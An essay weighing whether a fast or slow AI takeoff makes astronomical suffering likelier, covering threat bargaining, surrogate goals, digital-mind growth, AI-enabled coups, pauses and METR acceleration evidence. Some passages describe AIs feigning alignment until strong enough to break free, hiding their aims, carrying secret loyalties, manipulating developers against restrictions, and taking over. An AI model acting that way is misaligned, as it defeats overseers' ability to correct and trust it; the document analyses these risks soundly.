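Failed bargaining could lead to astronomical suffering if one side had threatened to create it. Suppose A and B each control 50 star systems. A wants 20 of B's systems and doesn't care about suffering. A threatens to use two systems' worth of computing to run minds in torment unless B hands over the 20. B considers this torment as bad as losing 40 systems.

Giving in would be less bad for B than the torment, so A thinks there is an 80% chance that B will give in. The threat is worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 2 = 15.6 systems to A on average. To make the threat believable, A builds an AI that will carry it out automatically if B refuses.

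But B has already bound itself never to give in to threats, because giving in once invites more of them. A finds this out too late, B refuses, and A's machine carries out the threat. A loses the use of two star systems and gains nothing, while B suffers a loss it considers equal to losing 40. If one star could support 10²⁵ minds, as Sotala and Gloor estimate, 2 × 10²⁵ minds that had no part in the dispute are in torment.

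A would have made the threat even if it had expected B to refuse. A loses only two systems if it carries out the threat and gains 20 if B gives in, so the threat is worth making whenever the chance of success is above one in eleven. At a 10% chance, A gains 0.2 systems on average, even though B refuses nine times out of ten. When A loses little by carrying out a threat and would gain a lot from success, most of the threats it makes could end in torment.

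The threat in this example works only if B cares about suffering. If B cared only about paperclips, A would threaten to destroy paperclips. Two AIs indifferent to suffering might still cause it as a by-product of war, but they would have no reason to threaten each other with it. This route to an s-risk therefore matters most in a world where an AI with humane values faces a ruthless rival. That situation could not arise if one of them had already become a singleton.

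### Surrogate goals

The case for a fast takeoff is weaker if rivals can learn to make threats harmless. One proposal is for an agent to adopt a surrogate goal, an extra goal that draws threats away from what it actually cares about. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the market. If Bob has told his AI agent to treat Alice burning $100 as exactly as bad as the advertisements, she can threaten to burn the money instead. This threat is just as likely to succeed, and if it fails, Bob is unharmed.

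In the example above, B could build a successor that dislikes A using two systems' worth of computing to calculate the digits of pi as much as it dislikes the torment. B itself does not care about the digits of pi.

| What happens | Change for A | Change for B, by its original goals | Minds in torment |
|---|---|---|---|
| B gives in to either threat | +20 | −20 | None |
| B refuses and A creates torment | −2 | −40 | 2 × 10²⁵ |
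| B refuses and A calculates pi | −2 | 0 | None |

This requires A to believe that the successor really cares about pi. Suppose A thinks B has a 50% chance of giving in to a threat of torment, which makes that threat worth 9 systems. If A also sees a 10% chance that the concern about pi is fake and that B would then ignore a threat against it, that threat's chance of success falls to 45% and its value to 7.9, so A would prefer to threaten torment. DiGiovanni suggests that B could make up for such doubts by responding just as strongly to surrogate threats that take fewer of A's resources to carry out. In this case, even a threat that took no resources would only bring A back to 9.

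The successor must also respond to the new threat in the same way as to the old one. Oesterheld and colleagues tested this with language models in 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. They tried four methods:

- explaining the surrogate goal to the model in its instructions;
- training the model to give the same answers to both kinds of threat;
- asking the model to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary one and respond to that, each in a separate conversation;
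- using the same three steps with a model specially trained to translate.

The second method and a version of the three-step method worked about equally well, and both worked much better than instructions alone. The three-step method had the fewest side effects on the models' other behaviour. One advantage of using separate conversations is that the model choosing whether to give in never receives the information that the real threat is harmless. That information might make it less likely to give in, which would defeat the purpose.

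The experiment shows that engineers can make a language model treat the two kinds of threat similarly when its only choices are to give in or refuse. It doesn't show that a powerful rival would trust the arrangement. The training experiments also used GPT-3.5, which was an old model by 2026.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if this holds no matter how the parties would otherwise have bargained, so they don't first have to agree on what is fair. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies versions that rely on commitments other parties can verify afterwards.

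Another kind is renegotiation. In DiGiovanni's example, two AIs are deciding what values to give a joint successor. One demands a 50% share for its own values, and the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it gets less. These demands can't both be met, so the device goes off. The AIs could instead keep their demands but add a rule that each will try to take over without such devices if talks fail and both have adopted the rule. They might also agree to accept the result of a simulated war. Either change would make failure less destructive without weakening either AI's demand.

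An agent might still refuse to take part because its rival may demand more if failure becomes less harmful, much as insured people sometimes take more risks. The agent can guard against this by taking part only if its rival's demands stay the same. But rivals who reject the arrangement altogether might bargain harder against anyone known to accept it. The two sides could also disagree about which improvement to adopt, which would bring back the original problem in a new form.

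*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives a partial solution. It shows that, under certain assumptions, agents will always be at least as willing to use bargaining programs that guarantee each of them a minimum result as programs without that guarantee. The minimum is the worst an agent could get from any efficient deal, which in a simple dispute is what it would have if it gave the other side everything it demanded. In the example with A and B, this would limit B's loss to 20 systems instead of 40, with no torment.

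The result assumes that the agents commit independently, don't expect that rivals who refuse to take part will punish them for taking part, and can check how a rival's program would have responded to other programs. DiGiovanni now thinks one of the published algorithms needs reworking, because it offers the minimum unconditionally, which leaves a rival little to lose by demanding more.

He expects advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without special effort, but he isn't confident enough to leave it to chance. People could rule out these improvements by accident. For instance, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. An AI that hurried into a crude commitment could also make later improvements impossible.

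Since 2025 the Center has tried to reduce this danger. According to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, it began drafting policies for AI companies and studied how its own proposals might backfire. DiGiovanni's 2026 agenda adds tests of whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements. He has found that the models mostly reason poorly about the subject, even when given a lot of background material.

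If such methods work, a fast takeoff would prevent less conflict. In the earlier invented example, conflict led to astronomical suffering in 4% of multipolar outcomes. If safe bargaining prevented three-quarters of those cases, the risk would be 0.2% after a fast takeoff and 0.5% after a slow one. A fast takeoff would then reduce the risk by 0.3 percentage points instead of 1.2.

### Suffering without a rival

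A singleton doesn't need to threaten anyone, but its workers and simulations could still suffer. It might also want to cause suffering. DiGiovanni warns that an AI could develop vengeful motives if its training rewarded them, as evolution seems to have rewarded them in people. Nobody could stop a singleton from causing either kind of suffering for as long as it liked.

There is some evidence that training can produce malicious behaviour nobody intended, a danger that removing rivals would not address. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page summarises a study by Jan Betley and colleagues, who trained language models to write insecure computer code. Some of the models then gave malicious advice and claimed that AI should enslave humans, with up to half of their answers misaligned in some cases. Written answers don't prove that a model has a lasting wish to hurt anyone, but the Center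 considers malicious AI characters especially worrying for s-risks and now studies them alongside conflict.

Someone who favours a fast takeoff could reply that it still prevents some of the worst suffering, because deliberate torment can be far more intense than suffering that is a by-product. If the torment were a thousand times as intense for the same amount of computing, the two systems in A's threat would contain as much suffering as 2,000 systems full of unhappy workers. But a singleton might control billions of systems, so it could cause more suffering through indifference than two rivals would through a threat. Even if singletons were equally dangerous however they arose, a fast takeoff would reduce the total chance of an s-risk only if they were less likely than multipolar outcomes to cause one.

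### Quick death

A simpler argument for a fast takeoff is that if an AI is going to take over and kill everyone, it may be better for this to happen suddenly than after years in which people lose their income, rights and safety. Tomasik describes a popular picture of such a takeover, in which an uncontrolled AI ends all suffering on Earth by killing everything alive.

A fast takeoff might make killing more likely because an AI that developed very quickly might not need to trade with people. Tomasik compares this case to Europeans slaughtering Native Americans. He suggests that in a slow takeoff, machines could first become useful trading partners, then put people out of business and gradually gain political power.

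The possible difference in suffering for people now alive is large. Twenty years of misery for eight billion people would come to 1.6 × 10¹¹ person-years. If everyone died after one terrible month, the total would be about 6.7 × 10⁸, or 240 times less. But they would also lose the rest of their lives, so the quick death is better for them only if the years they missed would have been worse than death. Many people might prefer twenty hard years with their families to a quick death.

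The argument applies only to people alive now, because how quickly they die doesn't affect minds the AI creates later. That is why Tomasik answers "not necessarily" when he asks whether such a takeover would mean less suffering in the long run.

Even for people now alive, a fast takeoff might not bring a quick death. An AI that became far more capable than people within a month might still depend on human workers for years while it built factories and power stations, and it could treat them terribly. It might also keep some people for experiments, or as hostages if it had a rival that cared about them. The conquest of the Americas, Tomasik's own comparison, lasted for centuries and caused immense suffering.

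A slow loss of power need not be miserable either. People who no longer controlled the economy might still live comfortably for decades if machines produced enough and somebody shared it with them. The argument also assumes that an AI will take over at either speed, so it leaves out the futures in which people use the extra time in a slow takeoff to prevent the takeover.

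## The case that a slower takeoff makes it less likely

The case for a slower takeoff depends on what people would do with the extra time. Tomasik gives two considerations in favour of a slow takeoff and two in favour of a fast one. In a slow takeoff, more parties could help shape AI, compromise with each other and find less damaging ways to develop it. People also seem more likely to stay in control of AI, though this supports a slow takeoff only for someone who prefers controlled AI.

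Compromise is especially valuable to people whose concerns few others share. Suppose 5% of voters care a lot about whether AI workers can suffer, and the other 95% hardly think about it. In a takeoff lasting weeks, the developers would decide how to build the workers, and perhaps none of them would belong to the 5%. If the takeoff lasted ten years, the 5% could offer their votes to any party that promised to require painless designs. If such designs cost little, the other voters would have no strong reason to object. Tomasik makes a related point about brain emulations (detailed software copies of human brains). He thinks an arms race to build them would probably lead to more suffering than a more deliberate process in which altruists had more influence, even if those altruists didn't put reducing suffering first.

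A slow takeoff would probably also give governments and the public more time to notice what was happening. Tomasik expects this attention to lead to more discussion and to more people looking for ways AI could go wrong. Public pressure might help restrain an arms race, but attention could also start one. He thinks funding for unsafe research might grow 10 or even 100 times larger if militaries pursued AI the way the United States and the Soviet Union pursued nuclear weapons.

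### Finding and correcting errors

Tomasik suggests that developers could teach an AI values somewhat as parents teach children, with rewards, corrections and many examples of good and bad behaviour. They would have to do this while the AI was still less capable than people, because a more capable one might resist the lessons, or pretend to learn them until it was strong enough to break free. A slow takeoff would let developers proceed by trial and error, since most mistakes wouldn't be fatal, whereas in a fast takeoff the AI would amplify its initial values before anyone could fix a mistake. Tomasik thinks people who tell stories about an AI filling the universe with smiling faces wrongly assume that it is already superintelligent when it is first given values.

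As an example with invented numbers, suppose an AI's goals contain ten serious errors. Nine show up in its behaviour, and developers have a 20% chance each month of finding and correcting each of them. The tenth makes the AI hide its real aims. After a two-month takeoff, about seven errors would remain. After five years, developers would almost certainly have corrected the nine visible errors, but not the tenth.

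Bostrom calls the moment when such an AI stops pretending a "treacherous turn". Tomasik thinks it may be the biggest difficulty in teaching AIs values, even if takeoff is slow. A small update could trigger it, or the AI might just have had enough time to think about its situation. He considers building several AIs of different designs, so that those still behaving honestly could expose the others. But he isn't hopeful, because it would be hard to keep the AIs at a similar level and the first developers probably wouldn't pay for the extra ones. Simpler tools may help with some dangers. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading sent prices spiraling faster than people could follow, and an automatic circuit breaker stopped it.

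Tomasik also warns that a slow takeoff can still end with people losing control. He expects many uncontrolled AIs to emerge gradually, much as a national economy or a large corporation can come to pursue growth in ways nobody in particular chose. People might approve each step because it was profitable and changed little.

Correcting errors matters for s-risks because some mistakes would cause little suffering until an AI had vast resources. If a near miss first appeared in a system running a thousand simulated people, its developers could shut the system down, but they couldn't if it first appeared in an AI that already controlled a galaxy.

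### When digital minds multiply

The number of digital minds may grow faster or slower than AI ability. AI welfare researchers call this growth in digital minds a *digital minds takeoff*. It begins when no digital mind can fare well or badly, and ends when digital minds together have a large capacity for welfare, meaning that others can greatly benefit or harm them.

The two takeoffs could happen at different times, or one without the other. If AI surpassed people in every task but felt nothing, no digital minds takeoff would occur. Companies could also make billions of copies of a modest system that can suffer, even if AI ability had stopped improving. A digital minds takeoff could be very fast during a slow takeoff in ability. For example, a company might run 50 million copies of a system that feels nothing, then release an update that gives each copy a thousandth of a person's capacity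 for welfare. The company would suddenly be responsible for as much potential suffering as a town of 50,000 people, although the update might hardly improve what the system can do.

Digital minds takeoffs differ in five main ways, and the thresholds in this table are only suggestions:

| Feature | The contrast |
|---|---|
| Speed | In a fast one, total capacity for welfare passes that of 10 billion people within ten years of the start. In a slow one, it does not. |
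| Timing | Early means that the first digital minds exist by 2034, and late means after that. |
| Altitude | Within 50 years of the start, total capacity reaches roughly that of 10 billion people (low) or at least that of 100 billion (high). |
| Progression | Capacity grows steadily (gradual) or in large jumps (discontinuous). |
| Distribution | All digital minds develop in a similar way (uniform), or different populations develop differently (disuniform). |

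The human population grows by about 1% a year, but the number of digital minds might double within days if enough computers were available. Suppose they start with the total capacity of 100 million people. At 10% growth a year, they would match 10 billion people after about 49 years. If they doubled every month, that would take less than seven months. People have historically been slow to extend moral concern to new groups, so laws and attitudes might fail to keep up even with 10% growth. A very fast takeoff would leave hardly any time for either to change, and people might feel threatened and give the new minds' welfare too little weight.

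A sudden change could also make people more concerned. If millions of minds appeared within a year and many of them asked for protection, people might stop regarding them as tools. A slow takeoff might never produce such a moment. Slow growth from a large initial population could provide both benefits, although the first mistakes would then harm far more minds.

People would be badly prepared for an early takeoff. Researchers can barely tell which systems might suffer, let alone measure how well they are doing, and no government has a plan. A later takeoff would allow more time to prepare. But early digital minds would run on scarcer and more expensive computers, so there would probably be fewer of them while people learned how to treat them. Most leading AI developers are also now in liberal democracies, whereas authoritarian states or rogue groups might take the lead later.

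Delay also has a downside for anyone who thinks creating happy minds is good, but the loss could be small compared with the benefit of a better start. If digital minds would otherwise flourish for a million years, a ten-year delay would lose one part in 100,000 of that time. If the delay made their lives 1% better on average, the gain would be a thousand times the loss.

A lower altitude, meaning less total capacity, limits how many minds a mistaken policy can harm. It would also make decent treatment easier to provide. Researchers tentatively favour keeping total capacity moderate for the foreseeable future.

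*Progression.* A jump could come from a new design, an update or the end of a temporary ban, and would give people little practice at a smaller scale. But it would provide an obvious occasion for new laws, which gradual growth might not. If growth is gradual, governments could set dates or population levels in advance at which protections would increase.

If several companies made different kinds of digital minds, a policy that suited one kind might harm another. Scientists would have to learn to recognise suffering in each kind, and the different populations might compete or fight. But variety would also let countries try different ways of living with digital minds and copy the best, and it would reduce the risk of creating a civilisation full of AI systems that turned out to have no welfare.

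On this analysis, slower, later and more uniform takeoffs tentatively seem better overall. A lot depends on whether moral concern, legal protection and scientific understanding grow along with the population. If all three stopped improving, a slow takeoff would only postpone the mistreatment.

A digital minds takeoff might be particularly dangerous if it happens before people know how to align AI. Developers who treated their systems decently might have to give up some safety tests, or might fall behind less scrupulous rivals. An AI could exploit their concern by persuading them that restrictions on it were cruel. If developers ignored AI welfare until they had solved the safety problem, they might end up with powerful AIs that were biased against digital minds.

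The numbers in this analysis are also tiny by the standards of s-risks. Even the capacity of 100 billion people is only a hundred-trillionth of the capacity of 10²⁵ people, which is roughly the number of minds that one star might support. So the treatment of the first digital minds matters for s-risks mainly if it shapes what later civilisations do. It might if early laws set a precedent, or if the people who design the first space-settling AIs have grown up regarding digital minds as equals. It would matter much less if humanity later reconsidered all its values before settling space.

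### Decisions that arrive too quickly

Norms are most likely to influence permanent choices if people agree on them before the choices are made. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that there may be very little time to reach agreement. They think AI that can do the work of human researchers will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and they estimate that the total intellectual work AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast. Once AI's total roughly equals the human total, overall research would advance far faster.

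To show what this might be like, they imagine the events of the century after 1925 happening ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

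Technological progress at ten times the normal rate is dangerous only because some things, such as human thought and action, don't speed up with it. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare it to a century in which technology advances at its normal rate but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Official procedures may not speed up either. In 2020, the US drug regulator held a key meeting on the first Covid vaccine almost a month after the manufacturer had announced its trial results, possibly because the rules required 15 days' public notice. At ten times the normal rate, a delay that long would see as much progress as almost ten months do now.

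Some of these decisions could be very hard to reverse. MacAskill and Moorhouse include the rights of digital beings and the ownership of resources in space among the questions people will have to decide. Suppose the first settlers are due to leave for other stars in a year, and no law says what they may do to the minds they create there. If legislators need three years to agree on one, the settlers will have left two years before it passes, and it may be impossible to enforce. If the settlers were leaving in twenty years, legislators would have time to pass the law first.

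Other agreements are possible only early on. If three countries each think they have a one-in-three chance of developing superintelligence first, they may all prefer a promise to share power to the risk of ending up with none. Once one of them is clearly ahead, it has much less reason to make that promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want people to work on power-sharing agreements before AI begins to accelerate research.

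They don't claim that rapid progress would be worse overall than progress at the usual rate. AI advisers might help people decide better and faster, though people would still need time to understand the advice and agree to it. A century of progress in a decade could happen even during a slow takeoff, so a takeoff slow enough for engineers to find errors could still be far too fast for parliaments and courts to keep up with.

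### Lasting power for a cruel ruler

The singleton that could prevent wars between AIs might also serve a single person. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) points out that dictators with strong narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits were involved in some of the greatest catastrophes in history. Althaus and Baumann think such people could cause serious existential and suffering risks with access to advanced AI or brain emulation. A sadist could create victims on purpose, and a narcissist might do so to punish disloyalty.

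Until now, dictators have needed other people. Soldiers have to fight for them and officials have to carry out their orders, and any of these people can refuse. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* considers what could happen when AI surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and cyberattacks. The head of an AI company, a head of state or a military commander might then seize power, even in an established democracy. The report identifies three dangers:

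- Leaders could replace people with AI workers who are loyal only to them.
- Someone could give an AI secret loyalties that are hard to detect, so that it appears to serve everyone until the coup.
- A few people could have exclusive access to the AI abilities that make a coup possible.

Wiblin (2025), in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, includes how fast AI improves among the risk factors. Speed could worsen all three dangers. If inspectors need six months to check an AI for secret loyalties, they could complete ten checks during a five-year takeoff but none during a four-month one. In a faster takeoff, armies would also have less time to insist that AI weapons obey the law rather than a particular commander, and even a short lead would give a company much better AI than its rivals, and so more exclusive power.

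A dictator's power ends at death, if not before, though successors may carry on the regime. A loyal AI could keep enforcing the dictator's wishes indefinitely. If the AI also controlled the settlement of space, one person's cruelty could affect far more minds than have ever lived on Earth.

This danger could cancel out the benefit of avoiding conflict. In the earlier invented example, a fast takeoff had an 80% chance of ending in a singleton and a 0.8% risk of astronomical suffering from conflict, while a slow one had a 50% chance and a 2% risk. Suppose that a cruel ruler causes astronomical suffering in one in 50 singletons that arise quickly, but in only one in 200 that arise slowly, because there is more time to impose checks. This adds 1.6 percentage points to the risk after a fast takeoff and 0.25 after a slow one. The totals are then 2.4% and 2.25%, so the fast takeoff is slightly worse.

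Nobody knows how often such rulers would arise. Past dictators had to outmanoeuvre and intimidate many people, which probably favoured the ruthless. Someone who took over with AI might need more technical foresight and less desire to dominate, and so might be less cruel. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin considers a stable worldwide totalitarian regime unlikely but potentially severe. He describes his ratings as initial intuitions.

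A slow takeoff could also lead to tyranny. An elected leader could use AI to remove checks on power one at a time. Growing inequality and AI-generated falsehoods might leave the public too poor and confused to resist. In a scenario Martin calls "Hell on Earth", AI makes propaganda so effective that ideologies glorifying suffering spread through society and permanently change human values. That spread could easily take years, so slower progress would not necessarily prevent it.

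### What slow change can make worse

Factory farming grew over decades in countries where people could discuss it freely, and they did not prevent it. Producers invested in buildings and equipment, customers got used to cheap meat, and each expansion looked much like the last. The same could happen with digital minds. If companies gradually came to depend on AI workers that suffer, a ban in the first year might cost a few small firms some profit, while a ban twenty years later might threaten the whole economy. By then, people would also have had twenty years to find ways to justify the practice. A slower takeoff therefore helps only if someone uses the added time to act before the harmful practice becomes too valuable to give up.

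Tomasik thinks sympathy for AIs could matter more in a slow takeoff, because AIs would work alongside people and acquire wealth. But he worries that they might also face the hatred that people have often directed at immigrants and prosperous minorities.

A slow takeoff may also give many more people the means to cause harm. Suppose five groups have enough computing power to create vast numbers of minds, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of deciding to torment them. The chance that at least one does is about 0.5%. With 500 such groups, it is 39%. Martin describes a similar spread of weapons, with terrorists gaining access to drones, cyberattacks and engineered diseases. He considers this kind of decay more likely than a stable totalitarian regime, though generally less severe.

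This objection is weaker for s-risks than for ordinary disasters. A terrorist may need only a small laboratory to start a pandemic, but creating 10²⁵ suffering minds would take something like the resources of a star. A world with 500 groups that had such resources might also have had time to develop inspections and policing. The objection would be much stronger if the groups had already scattered among distant stars, where nobody could supervise them.

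Competition may gradually wear down concern for digital minds even if most people start with good intentions. Suppose two equally large companies could each double in size every year, but one spends enough on treating its AI workers well that it grows by only 90% a year. Its share of their combined business would fall from half to 37% after ten years and to 7% after fifty. A takeoff that lasted a few months would leave little time for this to happen.

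A law that imposed the same costs on both companies would remove the disadvantage. A slower takeoff would leave more time to pass such a law, but the law would also have to cover competitors in other countries. Tomasik says that ethical limits on AI research in the West might give a slight advantage to less democratic countries.

### A pause is different from a slow takeoff

A pause before takeoff delays human-level AI, but the takeoff that follows could be just as fast, or faster if engineers kept building better computers in the meantime. A temporary ban on digital minds could likewise end in a sudden jump in their number. A pause would still help if people spent the time preparing laws and safety methods, or then allowed development to resume only in stages.

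Vinding (2024), in *Thoughts on AI pause*, doubts that campaigning for a pause is the best way to reduce worst-case risks. He thinks it is roughly as urgent to prevent horrific outcomes under human control as under AI control. A pause that gave people more time to learn to control AI would mainly address outcomes under AI control.

Vinding argues that people in control of advanced AI could still be cruel, indifferent or under pressure from competitors, so he finds it unclear whether human control leads to more or fewer s-risks. He therefore objects to the common picture in which humanity either loses control and dies out, which is bad, or keeps control, which is good. He thinks a realistic pause could be good or bad on almost any impartial moral view, and that most people campaigning for one are overconfident. He doesn't oppose their campaigns, but expects more benefit from research on AI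 designs that fail less harmfully and from persuading more people to prioritize s-risks.

Vinding's claim that the two kinds of outcome are equally urgent needs more support than he gives it. One could reply that a superintelligent AI would be far more powerful than humanity and could therefore cause suffering on a much larger scale, but people who controlled such an AI would have the same power. The reply is a better argument for a permanent ban on superintelligence, which would keep that power from both AI and people, than for a pause that eventually ends with people in control of it.

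Critics also worry that a pause would let more groups catch up with the leaders. Several might then reach superintelligence at about the same time, which would increase the risk of the conflicts described earlier. Supporters reply that a proper pause would stop the followers too. The leading powers would enforce it together, and it would end only once there was worldwide agreement to continue. However, a government strong enough to prevent all dangerous AI research might also be strong enough to suppress its opponents. Supporters point out that countries already control nuclear material and chemical weapons without living under a global dictatorship, and that large data centres are hard to hide.

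Tomasik thinks slower progress towards human-level AI would probably be good on balance, but he doubts that governments could fully control it, because they have rarely given up a technology for ethical reasons. He cites human cloning and autonomous robotic weapons on land as two of the few exceptions, though neither ban had been in place for long when he wrote. At that time, he advised against lobbying for restrictions on AI researchers and preferred to win them over as allies, though he expected that many of them might eventually want government limits.

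Even if a pause succeeded, it would still be unclear which kind of takeoff deserves the most attention afterwards. In a separate post, Vinding argues that lock-in could also happen when AI develops slowly, and that attempts to influence slow development may be more likely to succeed and less likely to do accidental harm. Someone who agrees could support a pause and still work mainly on the institutions and moral attitudes that would guide a gradual takeoff.

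## How to tell which kind of takeoff is under way

The arguments for a fast or a slow takeoff are useful in practice only if we can tell which kind is likely. Two useful indicators are how quickly AI ability is growing, especially whether AI is speeding up its own development, and how far the leading developer is ahead of its rivals. The developer's lead matters because a singleton depends more on a large lead than on a fast takeoff.

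### Time horizons and capability indexes

The best-known measure of AI progress is the 50% time horizon from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that a model completes half the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this length doubled every four months in METR's original chart.

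Another measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI ability from the research group Epoch AI. Naam says in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that five points on this index correspond to about one doubling of the 80% time horizon, the length of task a model completes 80% of the time. A horizon that doubles every four months would therefore correspond to a rise of about 15 points a year. Both measures rely on benchmarks, so they could be wrong in the same way.

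Time horizons have become hard to interpret. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, its estimate of how fast they had doubled since 2023 went from every 165 days to every 131. Older models scored lower on the new tasks, and recent ones scored higher. METR also measures some models late and skips others, according to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

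The times that people take to complete the tasks are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a four-hour horizon might be anything from 1.7 to 9.2 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all the horizons equally doesn't affect their growth. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which would make recent growth look slower than it was.

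Equal steps on METR's chart may not be equally difficult for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficulty rises with task length. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steadily improving series of models would therefore pass through the easier range quickly, and its time horizon would rise as sharply as if a takeoff had begun.

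In November 2026, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results as evidence of rapid improvement that is getting harder to measure. Models did worse on tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR staff asked the models to design new AI evaluations and considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can easily train AI on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but a computer can't easily check whether a new research direction was a good choice.

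Naam argues that benchmarks also greatly exaggerate what AI can do in ordinary work. Using figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI, he estimates that the time horizon at 80% success is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI estimate includes his own adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Horizons estimated from capability scores are 33 times as long as the OpenAI estimate and 41 times as long as the Google one.

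If that gap stayed the same, it would only cause a delay of about 20 months, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings, at one every four months. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. However, this evidence covers one company over a few months, and its staff may have started giving AI harder work as the models improved.

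### Evidence from inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's conclusions. METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

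METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the current acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. If the pace has doubled, that estimate implies it would have risen only about 20% without AI's help.

METR acknowledges that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Readers also can't examine most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that it could help other developers go faster.

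The result depends partly on three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* As thezvi points out, someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Whether progress jumped once or sped up matters for takeoff. Suppose an index that normally rises 15 points a year rises 30 in one year. The next year, it should rise 15 again if the extra points came from a single jump, but 30 if the pace has doubled. The newer models support a faster pace rather than a single jump, but they are only three models from one company.

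Staff gave much higher estimates. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence. In a May review, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, its framing and its use of questions that people are bad at answering.

Even if the answers were accurate, the whole company might not be 12 times as fast. If AI does 55% of the work 12 times as fast and doesn't help with the rest, and the tasks have to happen one after another, the total time falls by about half. Even if AI did that 55% instantly, the company would be only 2.2 times as fast, because people would still take as long to do the other 45%.

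Anthropic's own statements have changed quickly. In a public risk report in August, it said AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report with a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thinks they may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

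That threshold concerns whether AI-assisted research has doubled the pace of progress. On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall progress and the models it expected to build. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since only the first is about a particular model.

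Anthropic also rates how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. It reported 26% for August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, but its own models made the ratings. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, extrapolates from this data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of the year. But the staff METR interviewed said that AI still speeds up research mainly by assisting people, not by contributing on its own. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agrees with many of METR's conclusions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as adding that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI helps.

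Revenue growth offers a check for acceleration that doesn't depend on benchmarks. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Much of this rise in the growth rate could happen without any single company growing faster than before. Suppose one company earns 90 and triples its revenue every year, while another earns 10 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, because the faster-growing company becomes a larger part of the total. Todd notes that Anthropic's rising share has had this effect.

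### Can the acceleration sustain itself?

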